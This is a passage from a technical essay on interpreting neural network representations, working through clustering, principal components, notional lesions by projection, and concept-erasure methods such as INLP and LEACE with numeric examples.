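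If the clusters are not an accident of the sample, the vectors for held-out inputs should fall near the existing centroids, and clustering those vectors separately should produce much the same groups. The direction also needs checking, because an average of few vectors in a large layer is imprecise. Suppose 300 units vary independently within a cluster, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 50 vectors will typically miss the true centre by 0.2 × √(300/50), or about 0.49. If the centre is 2.0 from the origin, the estimated direction will be off by about 14°. With 1,000 vectors, the error falls to about 3°.

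Two separately trained networks can be compared by which inputs they cluster together, but not by comparing their directions number by number, because their units don't match. Comparing clusters is a more suitable test than Laakso and Cottrell's ranking of distances, which Shea considers stricter than necessary. Two networks whose clusters contain the same inputs would fail the ranking test if those clusters were arranged differently in their activation spaces.

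### When the clusters are misleading

A clustering program will divide any set of points into groups, even if they are spread evenly. The groups can look convincing, as they did in Bullinaria's reading model. The tree for his 65 averages grouped vowels, consonants and silent letters separately, with a few anomalies. He then clustered 72 individual words containing the letter "i". The tree seemed to separate the long vowel of "five" from the short vowel of "pick", but it put "give" among the long vowels and "pint" among the short ones. Whole families of words, such as those ending in "-ind", also seemed to be on the wrong side, even though the network pronounced all the misplaced words correctly.

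The tree reflected the spelling rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel, but not the exceptions, which the network had also learned. By Shea's rule, the cluster containing "five" and "give" could not represent a long vowel, because not all its members have one, though it might represent something about spelling. An experimenter who labelled it "long vowel" and removed it would be surprised by errors on "give".

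Bullinaria's explanation is that the network does not use distances between activation vectors. The output weights pick out certain directions in the space, and two points can be close overall but differ in those directions. The distances between his 72 words were also similar (mean 3.8, standard deviation 0.8), so he doubted that clustering them made much sense. Exception words still fell into the wrong clusters when he retrained the model with only 30 hidden units.

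This is a serious problem for Shea's claim that nearby points get similar treatment. The claim is true for points that are close enough, but in a large layer even the nearest neighbours may be too far apart. So before treating a cluster as a unit of analysis, one should compare distances within it to distances between clusters, and not rely on the tree alone.

Discriminant analysis uses class labels instead of clustering to find the direction that best separates labelled groups relative to their total spread. With fewer points than dimensions, however, some direction will separate almost any grouping. Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, found that with 160 words in the 300-unit space, discriminant analysis could perfectly separate long from short vowels, but it could also perfectly separate the same words after he had assigned them to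 two groups at random.

More data helped only partly. Even with all 511 relevant training words, the method failed on new words that the network got right. Since each output unit in this model stands for one sound, Bullinaria could compare the discriminant direction with the direction in which the output weights distinguish the two vowels. With a much larger set of words, the angle between the two directions was 113° in the 300-unit network and 24° in the 30-unit one. Removing the discriminant direction from the larger network would not have tested what the network uses to tell the vowels apart.

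He recommends using the output weights as directions. They match the network's outputs by construction, but they are available only for the last hidden layer and only for properties that output units represent. NETtalk had no output unit for vowels in general, so finding a direction for vowels would still require analyzing the hidden layer.

### Principal components and occupied regions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without using labels or groups. The first component is the direction along which the activation vectors vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A hierarchical tree shows which vectors are similar, but its clusters still have to be converted into directions. PCA produces directions immediately, though they don't necessarily correspond to separate properties.

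Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used PCA because he found that clustering showed the space only indirectly and drew attention away from how the network moves from one state to the next. His network had 70 hidden units and predicted the next word of a sentence, using a copy of its previous hidden activations as extra input. After training, he gave it two new sentences, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Their activation vectors differed along the second principal component until the main verb arrived, and then converged. The component apparently encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural for as long as the network needed that information.

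This is better evidence of a role than a tree would give, because the difference disappeared just when it stopped being useful. The evidence is still correlational, because Elman did not remove the component. He also had to look well beyond the largest components, plotting the first against the eleventh to see how the network marked a clause inside another clause.

Variance is therefore a poor guide to importance. In Bullinaria's model, the first three components accounted for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, about a quarter in total. The first two were enough to separate vowels, consonants and silent letters, but they misplaced many of the exception words, as the tree had.

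Shea accepts components as well as clusters, but he warns that if one set of axes accounts for the points, many other sets of the same size will too. People could then end up treating arbitrary axes as meaningful, as he thinks they do with single units. He therefore requires most components to correspond to regions that clusters occupy. Take three equally large clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each equally spread in all directions. Two components describe the triangle, but the variance is the same in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes works equally well. At most one axis can point at a cluster. If one does, the other is parallel to the line joining the remaining two clusters, and removing it would merge them.

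*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* prefers clustering to dimensionality reduction for a related reason: a small region of activation space may have a single meaning. This complicates a notional lesion, because the direction that stands for a cluster extends beyond the cluster's region through the whole space, and other clusters may lie partly along it.

### Clusters that are sums of others

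Some clusters may be combinations of others. Shea's example has clusters around the vectors *x* and *y* and a third around *z* = *x* + *y*. If *x* represents that the input has property P and *y* that it has property Q, then *z* represents that it has both. He calls *x* and *y* the basic clusters and sees no need to count *z* as another. PCA is one way to look for the basic clusters, subject to the same warning. He allows that a basic component might, by chance, never occur on its own in the sample, and it would then be genuine even though no cluster lay along it.

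Shea notes that a sum of activation vectors may lie outside the activation space, or that no input may be able to produce it. For example, (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) sum to (1.3, 1.3), which two sigmoid units can't reach because their activations stay below 1.

Whether one cluster is the sum of two others also depends on the origin. If *x* is at (0.8, 0.2), *y* at (0.2, 0.8) and *z* at (0.8, 0.8), then *x* + *y* measured from zero is (1.0, 1.0), which is not *z*. Measured from (0.2, 0.2), they become (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6), and *x* + *y* equals *z* exactly. In general, the origin that makes *z* the sum of *x* and *y* is *x* + *y* − *z*, the fourth corner of a parallelogram. If the layer combines properties by adding them like this, inputs with neither property should lie near that corner.

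### Weighting distance by its effect

Shea suggests a refinement, which he calls processing topography analysis, for cases where the same distance matters more in some parts of the space than in others. For example, when the weighted sum into a sigmoid output unit rises from 0 to 1, the unit's output rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but when the sum rises from 5 to 6, the output rises only from 0.993 to 0.998. Two activation vectors that differ in the second way have almost the same effect on the next layer, even if they are far apart in the space.

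Bullinaria's results suggest that this happens in practice. Training pushes groups apart until the outputs are clear, but it does little to pull the members of each group together, because large differences in the flat part of the sigmoid hardly change the output. Clustering by ordinary distance could then split a group whose members all produce nearly the same output.

To refine the clusters, Shea proposes measuring how much a small movement from each point in the activation space changes the next layer. The experimenter sets a threshold for what counts as a large change, maps where the response crosses it, and adjusts the threshold until the map has about as many regions as there were clusters. Clusters within the same region are candidates for merging, and a cluster that straddles a boundary is a candidate for splitting.

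We cannot examine every point in a layer of 80 units, but it is practical to measure the effect of small movements around the recorded vectors. Networks of ReLU units have more definite boundaries. Such a network divides its input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes and applies a single affine map (a linear operation plus a constant) within each one (Cavalieri, Kirby and colleagues, 2020). The same is true of the part of the network above a hidden layer, so a given movement within one polytope always has the same effect on the output. The network can still give different answers for distant points in the same polytope, so a polytope is not necessarily a cluster.

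The refinement answers much of Bullinaria's objection, but it makes the lesion a less independent test. If the experimenter draws clusters according to their effect on the output, we should expect removing one to change the output. Shea also wants the final boundaries to give each cluster a simple content, so finding simple contents afterwards would be weak evidence for the theory. He presents the refinement as optional and says that the basic proposal does not depend on it.

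### Choosing the origin

A notional lesion needs a direction, but a centroid is a point, which has a direction only relative to an origin. Shea doesn't specify the origin, and the choice can change the result completely.

Centroid directions measured from zero, where activation vectors start, tend to be similar across clusters of sigmoid or ReLU activations, because these units never have negative activations. For example, if two clusters have centroids (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.90. Removing the direction of the first centroid reduces that centroid to zero, as intended, but leaves the second with only 44% of its length, because most of what the lesion removed was common to both.

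The overlap can be worse in large layers. If 300 sigmoid units have an average activation of 0.5, the grand mean (the average of all the activation vectors) is about 8.7 from zero, more than twice the typical distance between words in Bullinaria's model. A direction measured from zero would then mostly reflect the layer's average activity and hardly reflect what distinguishes the cluster.

Subtracting the grand mean removes this common part. For the two clusters above, the mean is (0.65, 0.65), and the centroids become (0.15, −0.15) and (−0.15, 0.15). These point in opposite directions, so projecting out one also removes the other, and both centroids land on the mean. The lesion removes the contrast between the clusters, so its effects can't be attributed to just one of them.

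With more clusters, the side effect shrinks. Suppose *K* clusters of equal size are equally far from one another. Their centroids, measured from the grand mean, add up to zero, which forces the cosine between any two to be −1/(*K* − 1). After one direction is removed, each other cluster keeps 1 − 1/(*K* − 1)² of its squared length:

| Number of clusters | Cosine between two centroids | Squared length each other cluster keeps |
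|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0% |
| 3 | −1/2 | 75% |
| 10 | −1/9 | 98.8% |

The centroid of the removed cluster moves to the grand mean in every case, and the distances among the other centroids don't change. With ten such clusters, the lesion comes close to removing just one. Real clusters differ in size, so the grand mean is closer to the large ones. Averaging the centroids with equal weight avoids this.

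The grand mean is a bad choice of origin when some clusters are sums of others. In the earlier example, *x* is at (0.8, 0.2), *y* at (0.2, 0.8) and *z* at (0.8, 0.8). Adding an equally large cluster at (0.2, 0.2), for inputs with neither property, puts the grand mean at (0.5, 0.5). Measured from there, *x* and *y* lie in opposite directions, and *z* is at right angles to both. Removing *x* therefore also removes *y*, which doesn't contain *x*, and leaves *z*, which does, unchanged. With the origin at (0.2, 0.2) instead, removing *x* moves *z* exactly onto *y* and leaves *y* unchanged, as a lesion of one basic cluster should.

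## Subtracting the cluster's component from every activation

Once an experimenter has chosen a direction and an origin, the lesion itself takes one line of algebra. Take zero as the origin for now, and let *u* be a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction. For any activation vector *h*, the dot product *u* · *h* is the signed length of *h* along *u*. Multiplying *u* by that number gives the component to subtract:

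*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*

The new activation *h*′ has no component along *u*, because *u* · *u* = 1 and so *u* · *h*′ = *u* · *h* − *u* · *h* = 0. The part of *h* at right angles to *u* does not change. In matrix form, *h*′ = (I − *uu*ᵀ)*h*, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and *uu*ᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of *u*'s entries.

If the origin is another point *m*, such as the grand mean, the experimenter subtracts only the component of *h* − *m*:

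*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · (*h* − *m*))*u*

Every activation vector then has the same component along *u* as *m* has, instead of none. The two versions differ by a constant vector, (*u* · *m*)*u*. If *u* points along one unit's axis, the version that leaves no component fixes that unit at zero, and the version that uses *m* fixes it at its mean.

Some properties need more than one direction, so the experimenter puts several perpendicular vectors of length 1 into the columns of a matrix U and computes *h*′ = *h* − UUᵀ*h*. The vectors must be perpendicular. If they aren't, removing them one at a time can bring back a component that was already removed. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), but then removing (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along (1, 0). Those two directions span the whole plane, so removing both correctly leaves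 (0, 0).

The formula changes the activation vector of every input, whether or not the input belongs to the cluster, except for vectors perpendicular to *u*. An experimenter could restrict the subtraction to the cluster's members, but then only those inputs could go wrong, so correct answers on the rest would be no evidence about what the cluster does. In a large layer, the subtraction barely changes unrelated vectors. With 300 units, a vector in a random direction typically has a component along *u* of about 6% of its length, but vectors from related clusters can have a much larger one.

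### Building the lesion into the weights

Shea describes the lesion as a change to the weight matrix. The next layer receives W*h*, where each row of W holds the weights into one unit. Multiplying the lesioned vector by W gives W(I − *uu*ᵀ)*h*, so replacing W with W(I − *uu*ᵀ) has the same effect as altering the activations. Each row *w* becomes *w* − (*w* · *u*)*u*, so it loses its component along *u*. If the origin is not zero, the experimenter also adds the constant (*u* · *m*)W*u* to the next layer's biases. If the layer sends its activations to several places, all the outgoing weights need the same change.

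In the invented network, with output weights of 2 and 1, the direction from the grand mean to the centroid of A and B is about (0.87, 0.50). Removing it changes the weights to about 0.06 and −0.11 and adds 1.47 to the sum. All four inputs then produce sums between 1.44 and 1.46, below the threshold of 1.5, so the network gets A and B wrong. Fixing either unit at its mean caused no errors because the other unit carried the same contrast, whereas removing the direction takes the contrast out of both units.

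Changing the incoming weights does not generally work, because the activation function comes after them. Suppose two ReLU units have weighted sums of 3 and 1, and *u* points midway between their axes. The activation vector is (3, 1), and the lesion should turn it into (1, −1). Applying the projection to the weighted sums gives (1, −1), but the activation function then turns this into (1, 0), which still has a component of 0.71 along *u*. No other incoming weights would help, since a ReLU unit cannot output −1. For the same reason, a notional lesion can send the next layer activation vectors that the intact layer could never produce.

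### Three units and three properties

Shea's most specific prediction concerns clusters that are sums of others. If an input falls in the cluster *a* + *b* + *c*, then after removal of *a* the network should treat it as it treated inputs in *b* + *c*. His example is an animal that is hairy, a pet and docile. Three hidden units are enough to work it through, with activations measured from an origin that allows negative values:

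- docile: *a* = (2, 2, 1)
- hairy: *b* = (−2, 1, 2)
- pet: *c* = (1, −2, 2)

These vectors are perpendicular to one another and each has length 3. An animal with all three properties produces the activation *h* = (1, 1, 5). The direction to remove is *u* = *a*/3, and *u* · *h* = (2 + 2 + 5)/3 = 3, so the component to subtract is 3*u*, which equals *a*. Subtracting it leaves (−1, −1, 4), which is *b* + *c*.

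The next layer now receives exactly what it would receive from a hairy pet that isn't docile, so it must respond the same way. In this idealised case, Shea's prediction follows from the algebra alone. With a real network, the experiment tests whether the layer combines properties by adding vectors, and whether the experimenter has found the right vectors.

Deleting unit 3 instead leaves (1, 1, 0). Taking the dot product of the result with *a*, *b* and *c*, and dividing by their squared length of 9, shows how much of each property remains:

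| Removed | Docile | Hairy | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direction *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| Unit 2 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| Unit 3 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

No unit lesion removes docility alone. Docility contributes 1 to unit 3's activation of 5, and hairy and pet contribute 2 each, so deleting the unit damages all three properties and slightly reverses hairy and pet. A researcher could use the errors to describe unit 3 accurately, but would see no sign in them that the layer represents three separate properties.

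### When the properties overlap

Real directions are rarely perpendicular. Suppose hairy is *b*′ = (−1, 2, 2.5), which equals *b* + *a*/2. A docile, hairy pet now produces (2, 2, 5.5). Its component along *u* is 4.5, so the lesion subtracts 1.5*a* and again leaves (−1, −1, 4). Removing only docility would have left *b*′ + *c* = (0, 0, 4.5), which is what a hairy pet that isn't docile produces. The lesion has also removed the part of hairy that lay in the same direction as docility.

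*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the general rule that if two directions have cosine similarity ρ, removing one by orthogonal projection leaves the other with 1 − ρ² of its squared length. Here ρ² is 0.2, so the hairy direction keeps 80% of its squared length.

The outgoing weights determine which answers the removal affects. If an output unit for "hairy" has weights in the direction *b*′, hairiness now contributes 20% less to its weighted sum. If its weights lie along *b*, the sum doesn't change. But an output unit for "docile" may have learned weights that give hairiness no influence, and it would then receive −0.5 instead of the 0 it gets from an ordinary hairy pet. An experimenter could see errors on either property after removing only one direction.

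To avoid this, the experimenter can subtract *a* but use a different vector, *d*, to measure how much of it to subtract:

*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h*)*a*

The vector *d* should give 1 for docile and 0 for the other properties, so *d* · *a* = 1, *d* · *b*′ = 0 and *d* · *c* = 0, which gives *d* = (1/3, 1/6, 0). For the docile, hairy pet, *d* · *h* = 1, so subtracting *a* once leaves (0, 0, 4.5), which is *b*′ + *c*. This is an oblique projection because it moves points at a slant to the plane they land on. Applied to the weight matrix, it gives W(I − *ad*ᵀ). Orthogonal projection is the special case in which *d* points in the same direction as *a*.

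Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map that deletes one direction and preserves another must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. In the example this minimum is 1.12, and the oblique map above achieves it. With a cosine of 0.99 the minimum is about 7, and the lesion would magnify small irrelevant differences between inputs. If two properties lie in exactly opposite directions, no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

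In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define ideal erasure as reducing the erased concept's strength to zero while leaving every other concept's strength unchanged. They accept that real procedures may fall short. They measure strength by the cosine between the activation vector and the concept's vector. By that measure, even the perpendicular example falls short of this ideal, because removing *a* shortens the activation vector and raises its cosine with *b* from 0.58 to 0.71, although the *b* component hasn't changed. The shares in the table avoid this problem.

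An experimenter can calculate *d* directly only if they know the other properties' directions. Two recent methods for stopping image generators from producing unwanted content similarly start from a list of concepts to keep. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) changes the weights only in ways that don't affect the listed concepts. The oblique lesion meets the same condition, because its change to W maps both *b*′ and *c* to zero.

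*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) first removes from the directions to be erased whatever the retained concepts can explain, then projects out the remainder orthogonally. In the example, this removes only the part of *a* perpendicular to *b*′ and *c*, which points along (2, 1, 0). Hairy and pet are unchanged, but docile shrinks to 0.4*b*′ instead of vanishing, so the network would treat a docile animal as slightly hairy. That may be good enough for an image generator, but a lesion experiment has to remove the property completely.

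### Finding the direction from labels

Researchers who wanted to stop classifiers from using information such as a person's gender developed a family of methods called concept erasure. These methods begin with labelled inputs instead of clusters. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activation vectors.
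2. Remove the classifier's weight directions from every vector by orthogonal projection.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the commonest class.

Each new classifier's directions are perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the removals don't undo one another. For a yes-or-no property, each round removes at most one dimension. INLP guarantees that the classifiers it found can no longer predict the property. The evidence that no other linear classifier can predict it is that the last attempt to train one failed.

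Repeating the procedure can also remove properties other than the target. Suppose all eight combinations of docile, hairy and pet are equally common in the overlapping example. A classifier that separates docile animals from the rest as widely as possible has weights along (2, 1, 0), because the other two properties have no component in that direction. Removing it turns *a* into 0.4*b*′, as before. Docile animals now look slightly hairier on average, so the next classifier uses the direction *b*′, and the next projection deletes it. After two rounds, both docility and hairiness are gone.

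INLP has this problem because it removes the direction a classifier uses to detect the property, which differs from the direction in which the property moves the activation vector. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) instead remove the direction between the average vector of inputs with the property and the average of those without it. They call this Mean Projection, and it takes a single step.

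When Shea's notional lesion uses the grand mean as its origin, it is equivalent to Mean Projection with "belongs to the cluster" as the property. The grand mean lies on the line between the cluster's centroid and the average of all the other vectors, so both methods remove the same direction. Any guarantee for Mean Projection therefore holds for the lesion in this case.

Another method, RLACE, looks for the direction by adversarial training. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a linear map of limited rank trained to prevent this. RLACE has no formula for the direction, so the result depends on how well the training goes.

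### Equalising the means

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call a property linearly guarded if no linear predictor of it does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, a family of error measures that includes the standard ones for training classifiers. They prove that a property is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean activation vector, so a linear method has to make these means equal.

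One half of the proof is short. A linear predictor's average loss on a class can't be lower than its loss at the class's mean. If all the classes have the same mean, the predictor can't do better than it would if every input produced that mean, in which case it could only guess.

Mean Projection moves the class means together, so it guarantees linear guardedness for a yes-or-no property. But so do many other maps. Any linear map works if it sends the difference between the class means to zero, whatever it does to the rest of the space. LEACE is the one that changes the activation vectors least, measured by the average squared distance they move. For a yes-or-no property, its formula reduces to

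*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · (*h* − *m*))*v*, with *d* = Σ⁻¹*v* / (*v* · Σ⁻¹*v*)

where *m* is the grand mean, *v* is the difference between the two class means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the units' activations vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a great deal for other reasons.

This is the oblique removal from the example, with *d* estimated from data. When all eight combinations of properties are equally common, *v* equals *a*, and the formula gives *d* = (1/3, 1/6, 0). LEACE therefore removes docility and leaves hairiness unchanged, apart from a constant shift due to the origin, without being given the direction that represents hairiness. Mean Projection also guards docility here, but it damages hairiness, like the orthogonal lesion.

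*MidSteer* (2026) states that removing a direction by ordinary projection is the same as LEACE if the activations have a mean of zero, the same variance in every direction and no correlations.

For a property with several classes, LEACE removes at most one dimension fewer than the number of classes. Belrose and colleagues compared it with INLP on 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech with some success after INLP. With 360 dimensions removed, an experimenter could hardly attribute the resulting errors to the loss of part-of-speech information.

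Even LEACE leaves nothing of the representation when it has to erase a large enough set of properties. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) works through a case in which the property to erase has as many independent dimensions as the representation. The only map that meets the erasure condition then sends every vector to zero, even though some of the correlations are small.

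### Properties that occur together

LEACE separates docile from hairy in the example only because neither predicts the other. Suppose instead that 80% of docile animals are hairy and 20% of the others are. The difference between the class means becomes *v* = *a* + 0.6*b*′, because docile animals are also hairier on average. Apart from the constant shift, LEACE subtracts all of *v* from docile animals, which leaves the hairy ones at 0.4*b*′ and the hairless ones at −0.6*b*′. The averages for docile and other animals now match, as LEACE guarantees. But the docile ones are still distinguishable among hairy animals, since they are at 0.4*b*′ and the others are at *b*′.

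*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a method makes the average vector of docile animals equal to that of other animals among hairy animals, and does the same among hairless ones. Docile animals as a whole will still differ from the rest by 0.6 times the average difference between hairy and hairless animals, so the first difference disappears only if the second does. When two properties are associated, then, no method can guard one both overall and within each class of the other without removing the other's linear signal.

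He and colleagues guard within classes. Their method, TC-LEACE, takes labels for both properties and equalises the means within each class of the property to be kept. In the example, it sends the direction *a* to zero, rather than *a* + 0.6*b*′. They developed it for cases such as chest X-rays, where 88% of the images that show a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Ravfogel and colleagues had already proposed a similar refinement of INLP, in which each round trains its classifier on the inputs of a single class.

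*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLICE, an oblique projection that keeps overall guardedness. It removes the same direction as LEACE while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as "hairy". This is possible as long as the two labels don't depend on the same direction. When docility and hairiness are associated, He and colleagues' theorem implies that SPLICE must leave some trace of docility within the hairy or the hairless animals.

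For lesion experiments, TC-LEACE seems better for testing what docility contributes beyond its association with hairiness. LEACE and SPLICE suit experiments that must remove everything that linearly predicts docility, including whatever comes from hairiness.

Holstege and colleagues also show that if someone retrains the last layer after the removal, without penalising large weights, all projections that send the same directions to zero lead to the same predictions, because the new weights compensate for any difference in where the remaining vectors land. Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer because they want an accurate classifier that ignores the property. In a lesion experiment the weights stay fixed, so orthogonal and oblique projections that satisfy the same guarantee can cause different errors.

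### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Two groups can have equal means and still differ in other ways. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors until a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered it with 85% accuracy. The layers above a lesion also form a neural network, so showing that a linear classifier can't recover a property at an early layer doesn't show that the rest of the network has lost access to it.

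Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They work from the first layer to the last and fit each removal to activations that the earlier removals have already changed. Fitting all the removals on the intact network could fail, because a removal in one layer changes the activations in the next.

The guarantee covers the error measures used in training, not the number of right answers, so a linear threshold can sometimes beat guessing even after the means match. Suppose three docile animals all score 0 on some direction and three non-docile animals score −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average 0, but a threshold at −0.5 sorts five of the six correctly.

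The guarantees also hold only for the data used to calculate the lesion. He and colleagues show that, when activations are rescaled to equal variance and the property's signal is strong, the squared difference in means left on new inputs grows with the ratio of units to fitting inputs. An experimenter should therefore calculate the direction on one set of inputs and count errors on another.

Some newer methods are designed to remove more than differences in means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains an orthogonal projection to match the groups' distributions, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) maps the members of one group onto those of the other so that no predictor can tell the groups apart. Belrose and colleagues suspect that doing this for arbitrary data destroys other information unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

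Completely removing a property across all inputs can still leave it recoverable, as an example from He and colleagues shows. Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of being docile and, independently, a 50% chance of being hairy, and an activation encodes only whether exactly one of these is true. The activation alone gives no information about docility, but a later layer that also receives information about hairiness from elsewhere can compute docility exactly.

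## Which misclassifications would confirm the inferred role

The algebra of a notional lesion determines which activation vectors reach the next layer. An experimenter sees the network's answers, so to test what a cluster represents, they have to predict those answers in advance. Shea makes four predictions about removing a cluster and one about deleting a unit. He doesn't list the contrary results in the right-hand column, but they follow from what he predicts:

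| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The network does no better than chance on inputs from the removed cluster. | These inputs keep their right answers. |
| It also fails on new inputs that have the property. | It fails on the inputs used to find the cluster, but not on new ones. |
| It handles other inputs about as well as before. | Accuracy falls just as far on inputs outside the cluster. |
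| It treats inputs in cluster *a* + *b* + *c* as it used to treat those in *b* + *c*. | Its answers to these inputs don't match its earlier answers to inputs in *b* + *c*. |
| Deleting a unit that plays no significant part in any cluster makes little or no difference. | Deleting such a unit causes many errors. |

Lesioning the cluster should make the network misclassify inputs from that cluster without affecting how it classifies all other inputs. These two results are much stronger evidence together than separately, because a lesion that disabled the whole layer would also produce the first, and a lesion that did nothing would also produce the second.

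The prediction about new inputs is closest to Shea's original argument, which used clusters to explain how networks classify inputs outside the training set. Testing it also guards against directions that fit accidents of the sample, like the one Bullinaria found between two random groups of words. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) took the same precaution in *RAVEL* with the language model Llama2-7B. They used half the entities to find the part of an activation vector that encodes one attribute, such as a city's country, and tested the result on others. The parts they found in the early layers did not carry over to unseen cities.

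Sometimes the network misclassifies most new inputs as predicted but still classifies a few correctly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes one cause in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Their training rewards using as few directions as possible. Since every pig is a mammal, an autoencoder can use one direction for a pig instead of two if it learns one for pigs and another for all other mammals. Removing the apparent "mammal" direction would then not affect pigs. In another of the paper's examples, a direction for words beginning with S misses an arbitrary 5% of them. Before concluding that the network doesn't need a property, an experimenter should check whether the activations for the correctly classified inputs had any component in the removed direction.

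Medler and colleagues' lesions of a logic network with value units give some support to Shea's prediction about idle units. They found no structure in the activations of unit H8, and deleting it caused no errors. But they analysed each unit separately, whereas Shea's prediction concerns clusters across the layer. Deleting one unit is also a weak test in a large network, where removing almost any single unit doesn't impair performance. A better test would compare the effects of lesioning groups of units that help to separate clusters with those of lesioning equally large groups that don't, fixing the units at their means instead of at zero.

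### What "chance" means after a removal

Suppose a network classifies images of the ten digits, each equally common, and each digit forms one tight cluster. Orthogonal projection never moves two points farther apart, so a tight cluster stays tight. If the lesion sends the whole cluster to nearly one point, the network gives every image in it the same label. Accuracy on that digit is then close to 0% or 100%, rather than the 10% expected from guessing.

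If the origin is the grand mean, removing any cluster sends its centroid to the grand mean, where the network gives one answer, say "8". If an experimenter removes each cluster in turn, restoring it before the next, accuracy falls to 0% on nine digits and stays at 100% on 8s. The average is 10%, so the prediction holds only as an average over clusters. Someone who removed only the cluster for 8s would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. They would find the mistake by removing the other clusters, because the network would classify those inputs as "8" too.

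The meaning of chance also depends on the question. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, deleted units from an image classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much deleting each one hurt recognition. They then tested groups of units on separate images. Their test for ski resorts was a two-way choice between ski resorts and everything else, balanced so that guessing would score 50%:

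| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

A network that guessed would score near 50%, but so would one that never answered "ski resort", because it would get every ski resort wrong and every other scene right. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to report accuracy on the ski resorts separately.

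The drop in overall accuracy shows how well the lesion spared other scenes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) points out that when all classes have the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the per-class drops. Misclassifying every ski resort image could therefore lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. The actual drop was 0.7 points, so at least 0.4 points came from other scenes. Averaged over those scenes, the drop is small, but it could be concentrated in a few similar ones, such as snowfields. The same paper summarises a unit's effect by its largest drop on any one class. Similarly, the largest drop among the classes the lesion should have spared is a better check than their average.

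### Docile, hairy and pet as eight classes

When clusters combine several properties, Shea's prediction about *a* + *b* + *c* implies that the network will make systematic errors. The three directions from the previous section, *a* for docile, *b* for hairy and *c* for pet, give eight combinations. Let D, H and P stand for the properties, so that DHP is a docile, hairy pet and "none" is an animal with none of them. Suppose the network has one output unit for each combination and answers with the class whose centroid is nearest. Each class has 70 animals, all close to their centroid, and the intact network classifies them all correctly.

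Each docile animal has a matched sample, an animal that shares its other properties but isn't docile. If the experimenter removes direction *a*, measured from the centroid of "none", every docile animal lands on its matched sample. A confusion matrix, which counts the answers the network gives for each true class, then looks like this:

| True class | DHP | DH | DP | D | HP | H | P | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
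| DHP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| DP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| HP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The network now classifies 280 of the 560 animals correctly, or 50%. It gets none of the docile animals right, whereas guessing among the eight classes would get 12.5% of them right. This result is consistent with Shea's wording, "no better than chance", but a researcher who expected 12.5% accuracy on the docile animals would wrongly count it against Shea.

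The network scores below chance because it still has the other information. Its answers are right about whether each animal is hairy and whether it is a pet, but they are right about docility for only half the animals, the rate expected from guessing.

For comparison, suppose that a different lesion also made the network fail on every docile animal, but spread the errors evenly over the seven wrong classes:

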